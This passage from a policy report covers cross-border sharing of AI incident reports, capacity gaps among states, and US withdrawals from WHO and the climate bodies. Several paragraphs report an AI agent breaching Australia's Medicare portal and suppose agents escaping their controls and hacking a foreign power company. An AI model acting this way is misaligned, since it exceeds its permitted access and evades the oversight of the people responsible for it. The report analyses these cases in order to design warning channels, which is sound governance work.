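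Laws that treat each incident separately can also miss harm that accumulates. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but no single image would have reached a high severity score. EU rules already require banks to assess computer failures together if they have the same cause. The same approach could help with near misses, since five small escapes by AI agents at five companies might reveal a common weakness that no company would recognise from its own case.

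The exercise covered only ten incidents, too few to represent every risk, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently. The escalations of the deepfakes and the psychological harm depended heavily on such judgement, because both reached only level 3 of 5 in each category of harm, below the threshold of 4, and became severe only when the assessors considered the harm as a whole. Five out of ten is also not a detection rate for the AI Act or SB 53, because the exercise tested the new procedure, while the criticisms of the laws come from reading their definitions. Since all ten cases were already public, the exercise cannot show how the procedure would handle hidden incidents or how many false alarms it would raise.

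The procedure discarded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, but confirming this might require a search of the developer's logs. A procedure that first requires confirmation that AI was a cause may discard the cases that only the developer can confirm.

The Medicare breach would probably have fit this test better than it fit the existing laws. Assessors would have escalated the case immediately if they had regarded an agent hacking a foreign government as a loss of control. Otherwise, it would still have been a good candidate for a near-miss alert.

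### Channels between governments

National laws give regulators information, but other governments see it only if there is a channel for sharing it. Governments use most existing channels to exchange testing methods or general assessments, and the channels meant for urgent warnings are mostly still at the planning stage.

| Channel | Operating | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Joint tests of released models and shared testing methods | Results that more countries can compare and use |
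| UK-Canada partnership | Cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes since 2024 | Regular exchanges on risks and capabilities, with sensitive reports going through intelligence channels |
| Paris Declaration | A signed statement | Common incident categories, timely reports and a public collection of test results |
| Singapore's pilot | Nothing yet | Voluntary reports of failures and near misses |
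| United States and China | Talks between officials and between leaders | A direct channel for warnings about serious incidents |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. This work helps governments interpret each other's tests. But the models were already on the market, so the institutes did not have to share anything secret. The network does not require members to report incidents, and Australia did not get early news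 of the Medicare breach through it.

Britain and Canada have promised more. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, they promise to improve information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States already has secure systems and rules for handling secrets. Britain and Canada also promise regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The announcement does not specify which incidents either country must report or how quickly. Intelligence channels also exclude most countries, and governments cannot use them to share information that companies have not yet given to any government.

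Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* on 9 November 2026. The governments include Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China and Google did not sign. The signatories say they are "committed" to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format.

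The declaration's details are weaker than that commitment. Signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on incident categories and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and other early signs of serious harm. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". But those early signs could include a stolen model or a near miss, which the AI Act and SB 53 mostly don't cover until harm occurs. OpenAI has therefore endorsed, in principle, prompt sharing of events like the Medicare breach, but without a deadline or a penalty for missing one.

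On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures, including those that did no harm, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Participants would first agree on categories and which details to record, then test secure ways to exchange reports. Wong compared this with aviation, where investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes.

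User reports could reveal failures that a developer has not noticed or does not want to discuss. They would be especially useful for models with downloadable weights, because a developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. They would not have revealed the Medicare breach, because the victim did not notice it. Wong made the proposal at a meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. The hosts said that expert talks would follow but did not say that the other countries had accepted the pilot. Wong had also endorsed a leaders' call in September for governments to share reports of serious incidents and consider a new international institution. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its first report in time for a July meeting in Geneva, provides general assessments, not warnings about particular incidents.

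### What did the United States and China agree?

The United States and China have the most capable AI companies and would gain the most from a warning channel, but they also trust each other the least. Talks on AI safety were one outcome of their leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not include American controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The proposal was part of a wider exchange on AI, which China Daily described as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

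The White House's fact sheet on the leaders' summit in Washington later that week, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on AI and an agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement", but they last edited their article on 25 September, a few hours before the fact sheet appeared.

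China confirmed the same two points the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in terminology, since the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, also describes matching commitments. The two governments had therefore agreed to create a channel, but announced it in separate statements rather than in a treaty.

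In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the dialogue would cover how to test models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list that subject. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what the recipient should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

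Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safeguards. Bessent gave the clearest account of these the next day, saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This principle concerns the use of weapons and does not commit either side to share information. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

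The leaders therefore followed up, at least in conversation with each other. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting mention neither a separate session of the dialogue nor a working incident channel, so it is unclear whether officials held the more detailed exchange that both governments had announced. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that a leader's endorsement alone produces "a channel rather than a process". Each country also needs agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

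A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its controls and breaks into a Chinese power company. Beijing sees only an intrusion from American servers and thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If Washington would call it an accident in either case and explains only after Beijing discovers the intrusion, Beijing has no reason to raise its estimate of the chance of an accident above 50%.

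A warning is stronger evidence of an accident if it arrives before the affected country discovers the problem, because an attacker rarely alerts the victim. If accidents and deliberate attacks were equally likely at first, and Washington would send an early warning after half of all accidents but only 5% of attacks, then an early warning would raise the chance of an accident from 50% to about 91%. These figures are invented, but they show why speed matters for trust as well as for repairs.

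The American government can send that early warning only if it knows about the escape. If an American agent had breached a Chinese portal as OpenAI's agent breached Medicare, the government could not have sent a warning for the first 54 days, because the company had no record of the breach. For the next 29 days, the government could have sent one only if the company had told it about the breach, which SB 53 probably would not have required.

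## How do differences in state capacity shape who shares and who benefits?

State capacity means the staff, laboratories, instruments, computing and money a state has for producing data, interpreting them and acting on them. A state may have one of these abilities and lack another. Services Australia, for example, could check a warning about its Medicare portal that it could not have produced itself. It had apparently noticed nothing in the 83 days before OpenAI emailed it about the flaw, but it confirmed the flaw within five days of the email.

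South African scientists produced and interpreted the first evidence on Omicron faster than any richer country. But only about 7% of Africans were fully vaccinated at the time, so African governments could do less with the warning than European ones. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the national laboratory in Kinshasa could identify Bundibugyo virus in 2026, while the provincial laboratory nearer the outbreak could not. Niger can measure its own weather but relies on foreign supercomputers to turn the readings into a global forecast.

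The same duty can therefore burden some countries far more than others. WMO's basic network requires about three and a half times as many surface stations in Niger as in Germany, because Niger is larger. Germany's economy is more than 200 times the size of Niger's. If every station costs the same, the required stations cost Niger about 700 times as large a share of its economy as they cost Germany. Emailing WHO about an outbreak within the 24-hour deadline costs nothing, but a government can't send the email without clinic staff who suspect an outbreak and a laboratory that can test for it.

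### How wide are the gaps?

*Global disparities in SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance* (Brito et al., 2022) found that in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, 78% of high-income countries sequenced more than 0.5% of their cases, compared with 42% of other countries. Speed differed more, with laboratories in high-income countries submitting about a quarter of their sequences within 21 days and laboratories elsewhere submitting 5%.

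Those figures are old, and Africa in particular has improved since. *The evolving SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Africa* (Tegally et al., 2022) counted over 100,000 African coronavirus sequences and found that more countries could sequence samples at home, which was faster than sending them abroad. Whether the sequencing machines still run depends on who pays for chemicals and repairs now that the emergency money has gone.

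Outbreak preparedness scores are less informative than they look. The average score in the 2021 Global Health Security Index, an outside assessment of 195 countries, was 38.9 out of 100. Somalia scored lowest, at 16, and the United States highest, at 75.9, yet more than a million Americans died of COVID-19. The index mostly records the capacity a country has and can't predict whether the government will use it. Since 2021, new grants have paid for laboratories and training in many low-scoring countries, while the United States has cut its health aid.

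The gap in weather data is easier to measure. In the least developed countries and small island states, only 9% of required surface stations and 13% of required balloon sites report to the international standard, according to the *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) from the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a UN fund for weather stations. Only seven surface stations report across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, about half of them African. In July 2026, according to WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026), nearly 90% of observations were still missing across the 77 poorest and island states.

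Comparable counts of the staff who compile emissions inventories are hard to find. The closest substitute is the record of which countries have filed transparency reports. As of June 2026, about two in five developing countries had not filed one. Where only a few trained officials compile the inventory, one resignation can stop the work.

For AI, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public documents up to August 2026. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting signs of risk, but only around 40% had them for responding to an incident. Fewer than 40% had them for audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. High-income countries did better overall, but only three of the 24 were lower-middle-income or low-income, so the results are weak evidence about most poorer countries. The method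 also gives higher scores to governments that publish a lot.

Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public testing teams, said in 2025 that it had over 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. The international network of AI institutes had ten founding members, and all but Kenya were rich. Computing power is at least as concentrated. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. The number has probably risen since, and a testing team can rent computing from abroad, though it then depends on a foreign company to keep the service running.

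### Three funds for building capacity

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and training. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) pays for weather observations. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international environmental fund, helps developing countries prepare their climate reports through its Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency (CBIT).

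| Fund | Who pays | What it buys | Running costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Fund | Governments and foundations | Laboratories, surveillance systems, trained health workers | Left mainly to national budgets |
| SOFF | Eleven governments and the Nordic Development Fund | Weather stations, balloon sites, training | Promised, through yearly payments for data that arrive |
| CBIT | Fourteen governments at first, now the GEF's general fund | Data systems, training, rules on which ministry supplies what | Not covered, though separate grants help with each report |

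The Pandemic Fund's board gives equal representation to contributing governments and countries that receive grants, according to the fund's *Inaugural Progress Report 2023–2024*. By March 2026 the fund had awarded $1.4 billion to 67 projects across 128 countries, or about $11 million per country (Pandemic Fund, 2026). It reports that these grants have mobilised $6.1 billion from international partners and $4.0 billion from the countries themselves, more than seven dollars for each dollar it awarded.

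That ratio deserves some scepticism, because partners may have planned to spend the money anyway and may not deliver all of it. A 2024 paper for T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks advising the G20, had already questioned the fund's ability to attract co-financing. At the GEF, only 55% of completed projects received all the co-financing that partners had promised, and 18% received less than half, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *GEF IEO Annual Performance Report 2025* (2025).

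SOFF works in three phases. First, a more advanced weather service identifies what is missing. Nigeria's service has advised Niger, for example, and Finland's has advised Bhutan. Then a UN agency or development bank buys the equipment and organises training. In the last phase, Compliance, SOFF is supposed to contribute to running costs each year if WMO's monitoring shows that the readings are reaching other countries. The justification is that a station in Niger improves forecasts elsewhere, so Niger should not have to maintain it alone.

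Compliance payments are most like the vaccine scheme that seems to have increased meningitis reporting in Africa, because countries get the help only if they share the data. A laboratory grant does less to encourage reporting, since a government can accept the laboratory and keep its results secret.

By June 2025, the GEF had approved 104 CBIT projects in 98 countries, for $188 million (GEF, 2025). Projects last three years on average, so this comes to about $600,000 per project per year. A country can also get up to $600,000 to prepare a single transparency report (UNFCCC, 2025).

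### What has the money achieved?

The Pandemic Fund reports the most impressive results, but they are also the hardest to check. In the Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), its board credits it with strengthening more than 12,000 health facilities and training over 140,000 health workers. About 71% of projects report improving disease detection, reporting and analysis. The Fund also reports that the share of supported countries meeting the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks rose from 14% to 52%.

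These figures come from the fund itself and do not include a comparison with similar countries that received nothing. Some of the fund's choices make its results look better. It contrasts the 22.7% death rate in Rwanda's Marburg outbreak with a historical average of "over 85%", but WHO puts the average at about 50%. Rwanda's result was still very good, though intensive care and experimental treatment probably account for much of it. Global warning depends more on the worst performers than on the average, and the 2026 Ebola outbreak took about ten weeks to detect. The fund's fourth round, which opened in April 2026, is a pilot aimed at the countries at highest risk.

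By the end of 2025, donors had paid $133.4 million into SOFF, SOFF had transferred $88.7 million to the agencies that run its projects, and those agencies had spent $42.2 million, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026). About 69% of the programme spending was transfers and grants to other organisations, which may not yet have used all of that money. Under 2% went directly on equipment. In Mozambique, the World Food Programme had spent $325,000 of the $5.2 million it had received.

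The results so far are small. Rwanda went from one surface station that met the standard to four, after about $1.1 million was spent on the stations, training and preparation for later work. Other projects have faced recruitment delays, floods and, in the Pacific, unexploded Second World War munitions. In Mozambique, surveyors found that a 15-metre building would cast a shadow over a planned station. Building a network in such places is slow, and 16 of the 23 countries with investment funding had only begun the work by December 2025.

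Modelling by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts suggests that extra surface and balloon observations could cut forecast errors by over 30% in Africa and by as much as a fifth in the Pacific islands, SOFF reports. The promise to share running costs is still untested because the Compliance phase has yet to start. SOFF needs another $150 million by 2027 just for countries that are ready to invest. It hopes to raise $200 million by selling investors a bond backed by governments and philanthropies, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Time to Scale Up*.

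The GEF's *Progress Report on the Capacity-Building Initiative for Transparency* (2024) shows that projects under the initiative (CBIT) had disbursed 36.6% of their funding by March 2024, nearly eight years after it started. Implementation reports rated 83% of the projects satisfactory or nearly so on their main objective, but those ratings come largely from the agencies running the projects. By June 2025, the GEF had approved funding for transparency reports in 111 countries. A year later, only 91 developing countries had filed one, so at least 20 countries with approved funding had not.

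The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of GEF Enabling Activities* (2022) offers a plausible explanation. It found that grants for reporting to environmental treaties did get reports written, but built less capacity when international consultants wrote them. It suggested keeping a semi-permanent local team so that a country would not have to start again for every deadline. Three-year projects are badly suited to maintaining such a team. The GEF's evaluators considered 64% of all completed GEF projects, not just those under CBIT, likely to have lasting results. The share was lower in Africa and the poorest countries.

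Future support may be tighter. In June 2026, GEF members endorsed $3.9 billion for the four years to 2030, according to DevelopmentAid's *GEF approves $232.5 million in new projects and endorses $3.9 billion replenishment* (2026), down from $5.3 billion in the previous cycle. IISD's *GEF Bulletin* (2026) reports that members at the same meeting asked how to simplify "burdensome national reporting" and questioned a cut to the climate programme.

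### Is there similar support for AI testing?

No fund on this scale appears to pay for AI testing teams in poorer countries. Existing support is mostly shared knowledge, such as the joint tests that the international network runs. Qiao and colleagues recommend going further by turning evaluation tools and case studies into resources that other countries can use and maintain themselves. That would help a government that already has a team, but it would not fund the staff needed to use the tools.

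A small team of ten specialists at $150,000 each, with $1 million of rented computing, might cost $2.5 million a year. That is about four times the yearly cost of an average CBIT project, and the salaries would be low by AI company standards. Twenty national teams would cost $50 million a year and compete for the same few experts, so a shared regional team would make more sense.

Money would not get the testers access to an unreleased model, because a company has little reason to give early access to a government that has a small market and no power to compel it. For most poorer states, the cheapest useful investment is probably a contact point that can receive a warning at any hour, and a few engineers who can tell which of the country's systems it affects.

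### Who should have to do what?

*Innovating ways to support developing countries in closing their basic weather* (Repnik, 2026) describes WMO's observing standard as mandatory for every country. A common rule is simple, gives every country the same claim on its neighbours, and makes sense where the missing data are the most valuable, as they are over Africa and the Pacific. The objection is that making a standard mandatory does not give countries the means to meet it. If the poorest states miss about nine-tenths of what a rule requires without consequence, other governments learn that they can ignore it too. A ministry that tries to comply may have to take the money from vaccines or schools.

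The Paris Agreement lets the poorest countries and small island states choose when to report, and lets other developing countries leave out some details if they lack capacity. These lighter rules avoid asking countries for data they can't produce, but they leave gaps in the data on the countries outsiders know least about, and a country that never has to report may never build a team to do it. How much the gaps matter depends on the risk. The least developed countries produce only a few per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, so their missing inventories barely affect the total, but a missing outbreak report from one of them could lead to millions of deaths.

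Duties can also depend on funding. The 1992 climate convention let developing countries delay their first report until money was available. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, links developing countries' ability to comply with financial help, and a dedicated fund has paid the extra costs they agreed with donors. The world has since eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the protocol first targeted. The protocol is the best precedent for conditional duties, though affordable substitutes and restrictions on trade with non-members also contributed to its success.

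If a duty to share data depends on funding, either side can suspend it. Donors can pay too little, and a government that would rather not report can always argue that the money was insufficient. SOFF postponed requests from Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia in February 2025 for lack of resources and approved them a year later. Waiting a year for a new weather station is tolerable, but an outbreak could spread before the next funding round.

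These objections apply to different kinds of work, so one treaty could use all three approaches. Passing on what officials already know requires little capacity, and every state should have to do it by the same deadline. Building laboratories and stations is expensive and benefits other countries, which is a good reason to make that duty conditional on funding that includes running costs. Lighter rules fit data such as small countries' emissions, where a late figure does little harm. Duties such as assessing an urgent report within 48 hours are more difficult. A poor state can't always meet that deadline, but relaxing it would delay everyone's warning, so foreign laboratories would have to offer help within the same 48 hours.

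### Who gets the credit?

In "parachute" or "helicopter" research, a foreign team collects samples or data, analyses them at home and publishes with little local involvement. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, thousands of blood samples went to laboratories abroad, and scientists from the affected countries later struggled to find out where they were. The countries that supplied the samples had no chance to learn how to interpret them. Such experiences give health ministries another reason to refuse future requests.

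*Stuck in the middle* (Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues, 2019) examined 7,100 papers on health in African countries. Of the first authors, who usually led the work, 53% were from the country studied. When the collaborators included someone from a top American university, the share was 23%. The difference might partly reflect the kind of research these universities do, and an author's position is an imperfect measure of credit. But the gap is large, and it suggests that partnering with a prestigious institution can leave local scientists with a smaller role.

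Several remedies rely on rules. Some journals ask authors to explain how local researchers took part, or discourage papers with no local author. Laboratories in WHO's influenza network must, under their contract, seek the participation of scientists from the laboratory that supplied a virus. There is little good evidence on the effects of these rules. Journals can't easily tell whether a local author designed the study or was added only to satisfy the editor.

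Moving the money and equipment probably does more. H3Africa, a genetics programme with American and British funding, gave grants directly to African institutions and let their scientists publish before opening the data to others. The growth of coronavirus sequencing in Africa also supports this. South African scientists could announce Omicron themselves because they had the machines, staff and authority to interpret the results. Neither case is a controlled test, because the funders chose institutions that were already strong. A country without such an institution would need years of funding for salaries before it could lead a study of its own outbreak.

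## What happens when a major state withdraws?

Even a country with plenty of laboratories and money can leave a gap in shared data if its government stops contributing. The damage depends on what other countries relied on it for. WHO's measles and rubella network has over 700 laboratories in more than 150 countries, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had funded it since it began 25 years earlier (Michigan Public, 2025). When the US government ended that support, the WHO Foundation (2025) launched an emergency appeal for $3.6 million, partly to keep 20 priority laboratories in Africa working.

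Other systems depend on one member for instruments, computing or expertise. The United States supplies about half of the Argo ocean floats, and its National Institutes of Health runs GenBank, a gene sequence archive. Other countries can eventually replace lost funding, but they cannot recover measurements missed in the meantime.

A contribution can stop in several ways, with different effects:

| What happens | What others lose first | Example |
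|---|---|---|
| A state leaves an organisation | Its dues and its legal commitments, though data may continue | Argentina and WHO |
| A state cuts funding | Staff, shipping and laboratories, often in other countries | The measles network |
| A state ends a data stream | The measurements, even if it is still a member | US flu reports in early 2025 |
| Others exclude a state | Its data, even if it would have shared them | Russian Arctic research stations |

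### Has the United States left?

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on 20 January 2025. On 7 January 2026 he ordered withdrawals from 66 more organisations and treaties, including the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC) and its climate science panel (IPCC) (WRI, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC*, 2026). No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*.

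The United Nations' formal notices give the dates of the US withdrawals from the WHO (*C.N.68.2025.TREATIES-IX.1 (Depositary Notification)*, 2025), the Paris Agreement (*C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)*, 2025) and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (*C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)*, 2026).

| Withdrawal | Notice given | Stated effective date | Position in early December 2026 |
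|---|---|---|---|
| United States from WHO | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Disputed |
| United States from the Paris Agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Complete |
| United States from the climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | Still legally a party |
| Argentina from WHO | 17 March 2025 | 17 March 2026 | Not recognised by WHO's members |

A state can stop participating in an international body long before its membership ends. Just Security points out that the January 2026 memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them. The IPCC has no treaty to withdraw from, so a government leaves by no longer taking part.

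WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. The United States left around $260 million unpaid, and RNZ (2026) reports that a State Department official denied that it had to pay before leaving. WHO's members disagreed, and in May 2026 they decided to suspend the country's voting rights from May 2027 if the dues remain unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former legal counsel, told the outlet that WHO still regards the United States as a member.

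The dispute also affects outbreak warnings, because the International Health Regulations bind WHO's members unless they opt out. If the United States is still a member, the regulations require it to report outbreaks under their older text, but if it has left, that duty is at least doubtful.

### What stopped at WHO, and who filled the gap?

The United States paid WHO an average of about $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to the US health department's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. At that rate, it would have paid about $1.36 billion over two years. WHO's members cut the planned 2026–27 budget by $1.1 billion, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The cut equals roughly four-fifths of the lost American money, though some of that money paid for emergency and polio work outside this budget.

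*WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 2,507 staff had left WHO by mid-March 2026, about half of them because it had abolished their posts. In May, as the Ebola response began, WHO's contingency fund held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million.

Other members have replaced some of the money. They raised their dues by 20% (WHO, 2025), and by February 2026 WHO had secured about 85% of its core budget (UN News, 2026). China promised $500 million over five years, though it was unclear whether this included the increase in its dues (Health Policy Watch, *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*). That is $100 million a year, less than 15% of what the United States used to give. China now pays the highest dues, but its voluntary donations were still low in 2025 (The Star,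 *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?*, 2026).

The replacement money is also harder to use. Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* calculates that donors had tied 91% of voluntary contributions to specific purposes, so WHO can't freely move them to the work the United States used to fund. WHO spent $3.4 billion in 2025 on an income of $3.1 billion, which suggests more cuts will follow.

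### Flu data stopped and then resumed

Soon after the withdrawal order, CDC stopped replying to WHO and stopped reporting routine flu data to FluNet, WHO's data-sharing system. But the most urgent warnings continued, because the United States still reported human infections with new flu viruses under the International Health Regulations, according to CIDRAP's *Uncertainty surrounds US participation in WHO flu strain selection meeting*.

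The disruption also reduced the number of flu samples American scientists received. WHO pays to ship many samples between laboratories, and it had less money to do so. From February to July 2025, CDC received 427 samples from 12 countries, according to Demetre Daskalakis, who led its immunisation centre until he resigned that August. The percentages he gave in Michigan Public's *Why next year's flu shot might not be as good as it* (2025) imply about 1,070 samples from 34 countries a year earlier. By the end of August, CDC had also received only two of the roughly dozen candidate vaccine viruses it normally gets. Daskalakis suspected that some countries might be wary of sharing with a government that had left WHO, which would be a form of informal exclusion.

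Shipments of samples across the network recovered by February 2026. Many wealthy countries paid to send their own, so WHO could spend its money on shipments from poorer ones. CDC scientists joined that month's flu vaccine meeting online and shared their data, as Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026) reports. Only a month earlier, the health department had announced that the United States no longer took part in WHO's technical working groups. One of the strains chosen at the meeting came from Pennsylvania and had been analysed by CDC. The United States needs a flu vaccine that works, so cooperation offers it an obvious benefit within months.

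Cooperation on Ebola in 2026 was less reliable. IBTimes UK's *US Restricts Disease Experts from Communicating With WHO Amid Ebola Outbreak* reports that officials restricted some government scientists' direct contact with WHO, though an administration official later said that up to 30 staff at the infectious disease institute could attend WHO meetings. In Health Policy Watch's *US Support for Ebola Response is Unclear Amid Opaque Funds Disbursement*, health law scholar Lawrence Gostin described contacts as erratic and said information often went only from WHO to CDC.

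Permission to talk to WHO does not restore the jobs lost when the American aid agency closed. The agency used to employ dozens of outbreak specialists, and its closure dispersed much of their expertise and the local organisations they worked with, according to KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?*.

### The case for leaving WHO

The US government blames WHO for serious failures during COVID-19 and argues that WHO refused to reform and lacked independence. It also objects that the United States paid far more than its share. It says it can protect Americans better by working with countries directly, and its bilateral health agreements are partly meant to do this.

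The complaint about cost is a better argument for paying less than for leaving. About 84% of the American funding was voluntary, so the United States could have cut that part and remained a member. The criticism over COVID-19 is stronger, since WHO received information from China late and could not compel it to share more. But leaving does not give WHO that power, and many members would object to granting it, as the United States did to milder changes in the health regulations.

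Argentina announced its departure from WHO shortly after the United States did. Its foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, said it would cooperate through bilateral agreements and regional forums while protecting its sovereignty over health policy, according to Nepal News' *Argentina formally withdraws from WHO* (2026). Argentina had not reserved a right to withdraw when it joined, so it relied on the general law of treaties, which sometimes lets a state give notice and leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* reports that WHO's Director-General advised members not to accept the notification as effective.

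The World Health Assembly noted Argentina's withdrawal letter in May 2026 but resolved that no further action was desirable. This left the country's status open, which makes it easier for Argentina to return. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*, compares the case with that of the seven Soviet-bloc states that tried to leave in 1949 and 1950. WHO treated them as inactive members, and they later returned without applying again, after paying a fraction of their arrears.

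Argentina's departure should have little effect on outbreak data. It contributed little to WHO's budget, and its ambassador promised it would keep following the International Health Regulations (Fletcher, 2026, *Argentina*). Argentina also remains in the Pan American Health Organization, which serves as WHO's regional office but has its own budget and members. The United States is also still a member, though by February 2026 it owed the organisation $136.5 million.

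### Leaving the climate bodies

The United States stopped filing climate data while it was still a member of the UN climate convention. The government did not submit its yearly emissions inventory, which was due in April 2025. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained the document through a freedom of information request and published it. The convention requires the United States to keep reporting until February 2027, but there is no penalty if it doesn't.

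Private organisations have filled some of the other gaps. Bloomberg Philanthropies offered to cover the American share, about a fifth, of the convention secretariat's core budget, and American universities set up their own way to nominate IPCC authors. Independent groups can still estimate American emissions, but they rely partly on government energy statistics, so their estimates would become less reliable if those statistics got worse.

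The Trump administration argues that many of these bodies promote climate policies that harm American sovereignty and the economy. Simon Stiell, the head of UN Climate Change, replied in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that leaving would damage American jobs and living standards. The list of 66 bodies did not include WMO, so the United States remains part of the weather exchange. Leaving the exchange would damage American forecasts almost immediately.

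### Satellite measurements of sea ice

Sea ice and open water give off different amounts of microwave radiation, so a satellite can map the ice through cloud and in the polar night. Scientists have an almost unbroken satellite record of sea ice from late 1978, and most of the data since 1987 has come from American military weather satellites. In late June 2025 the US government gave users less than a week's notice that it would stop distributing the data, citing a cybersecurity risk. It then postponed the cut-off by a month, and later agreed to continue until September 2026 unless the instruments failed first.

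The National Snow and Ice Data Center in Colorado moved its daily maps to AMSR2, a similar instrument on a Japanese satellite launched in 2012. Switching instruments can create a false trend. Arctic sea ice at its September minimum has shrunk by about 80,000 square kilometres a year on average. If the new instrument overstated the ice area by 160,000 square kilometres and nobody corrected it, the error would hide two years of average loss.

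Scientists find such an error by comparing the two instruments over a period when both were working. The American and Japanese instruments had overlapped for about 13 years when the warning came. In 1987, when the record passed from a NASA satellite to the first military one, scientists had only about six weeks of overlap.

The Japanese data prevented a break in the record, but AMSR2 was designed to last five years and was already 13 years old. Japan launched its successor, AMSR3, in June 2025. The main civilian record now depends on Japan much as it used to depend on the Pentagon.

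### The missing Russian Arctic

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and universities suspended most cooperation with it on Arctic science, although Russia had not withdrawn. INTERACT, the largest network of Arctic research stations, lost contact with its members in Russia, which has about half of the Arctic's land.

López-Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, measured how losing the Russian stations affected the network. They used climate models to estimate eight conditions across the Arctic, including temperature, snow depth, plant biomass and soil carbon. They then compared conditions at 60 stations with those across the whole region, and repeated the comparison without the 17 stations in Russia.

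The full network was already unrepresentative, because its stations tended to be in warmer and wetter places with deeper snow and less carbon in the soil. Removing the Russian stations made this markedly worse. For some conditions, the bias was as large as the change that models project from global warming by the end of the century, so an average of the remaining stations could be wrong by as much as the change scientists were trying to detect.

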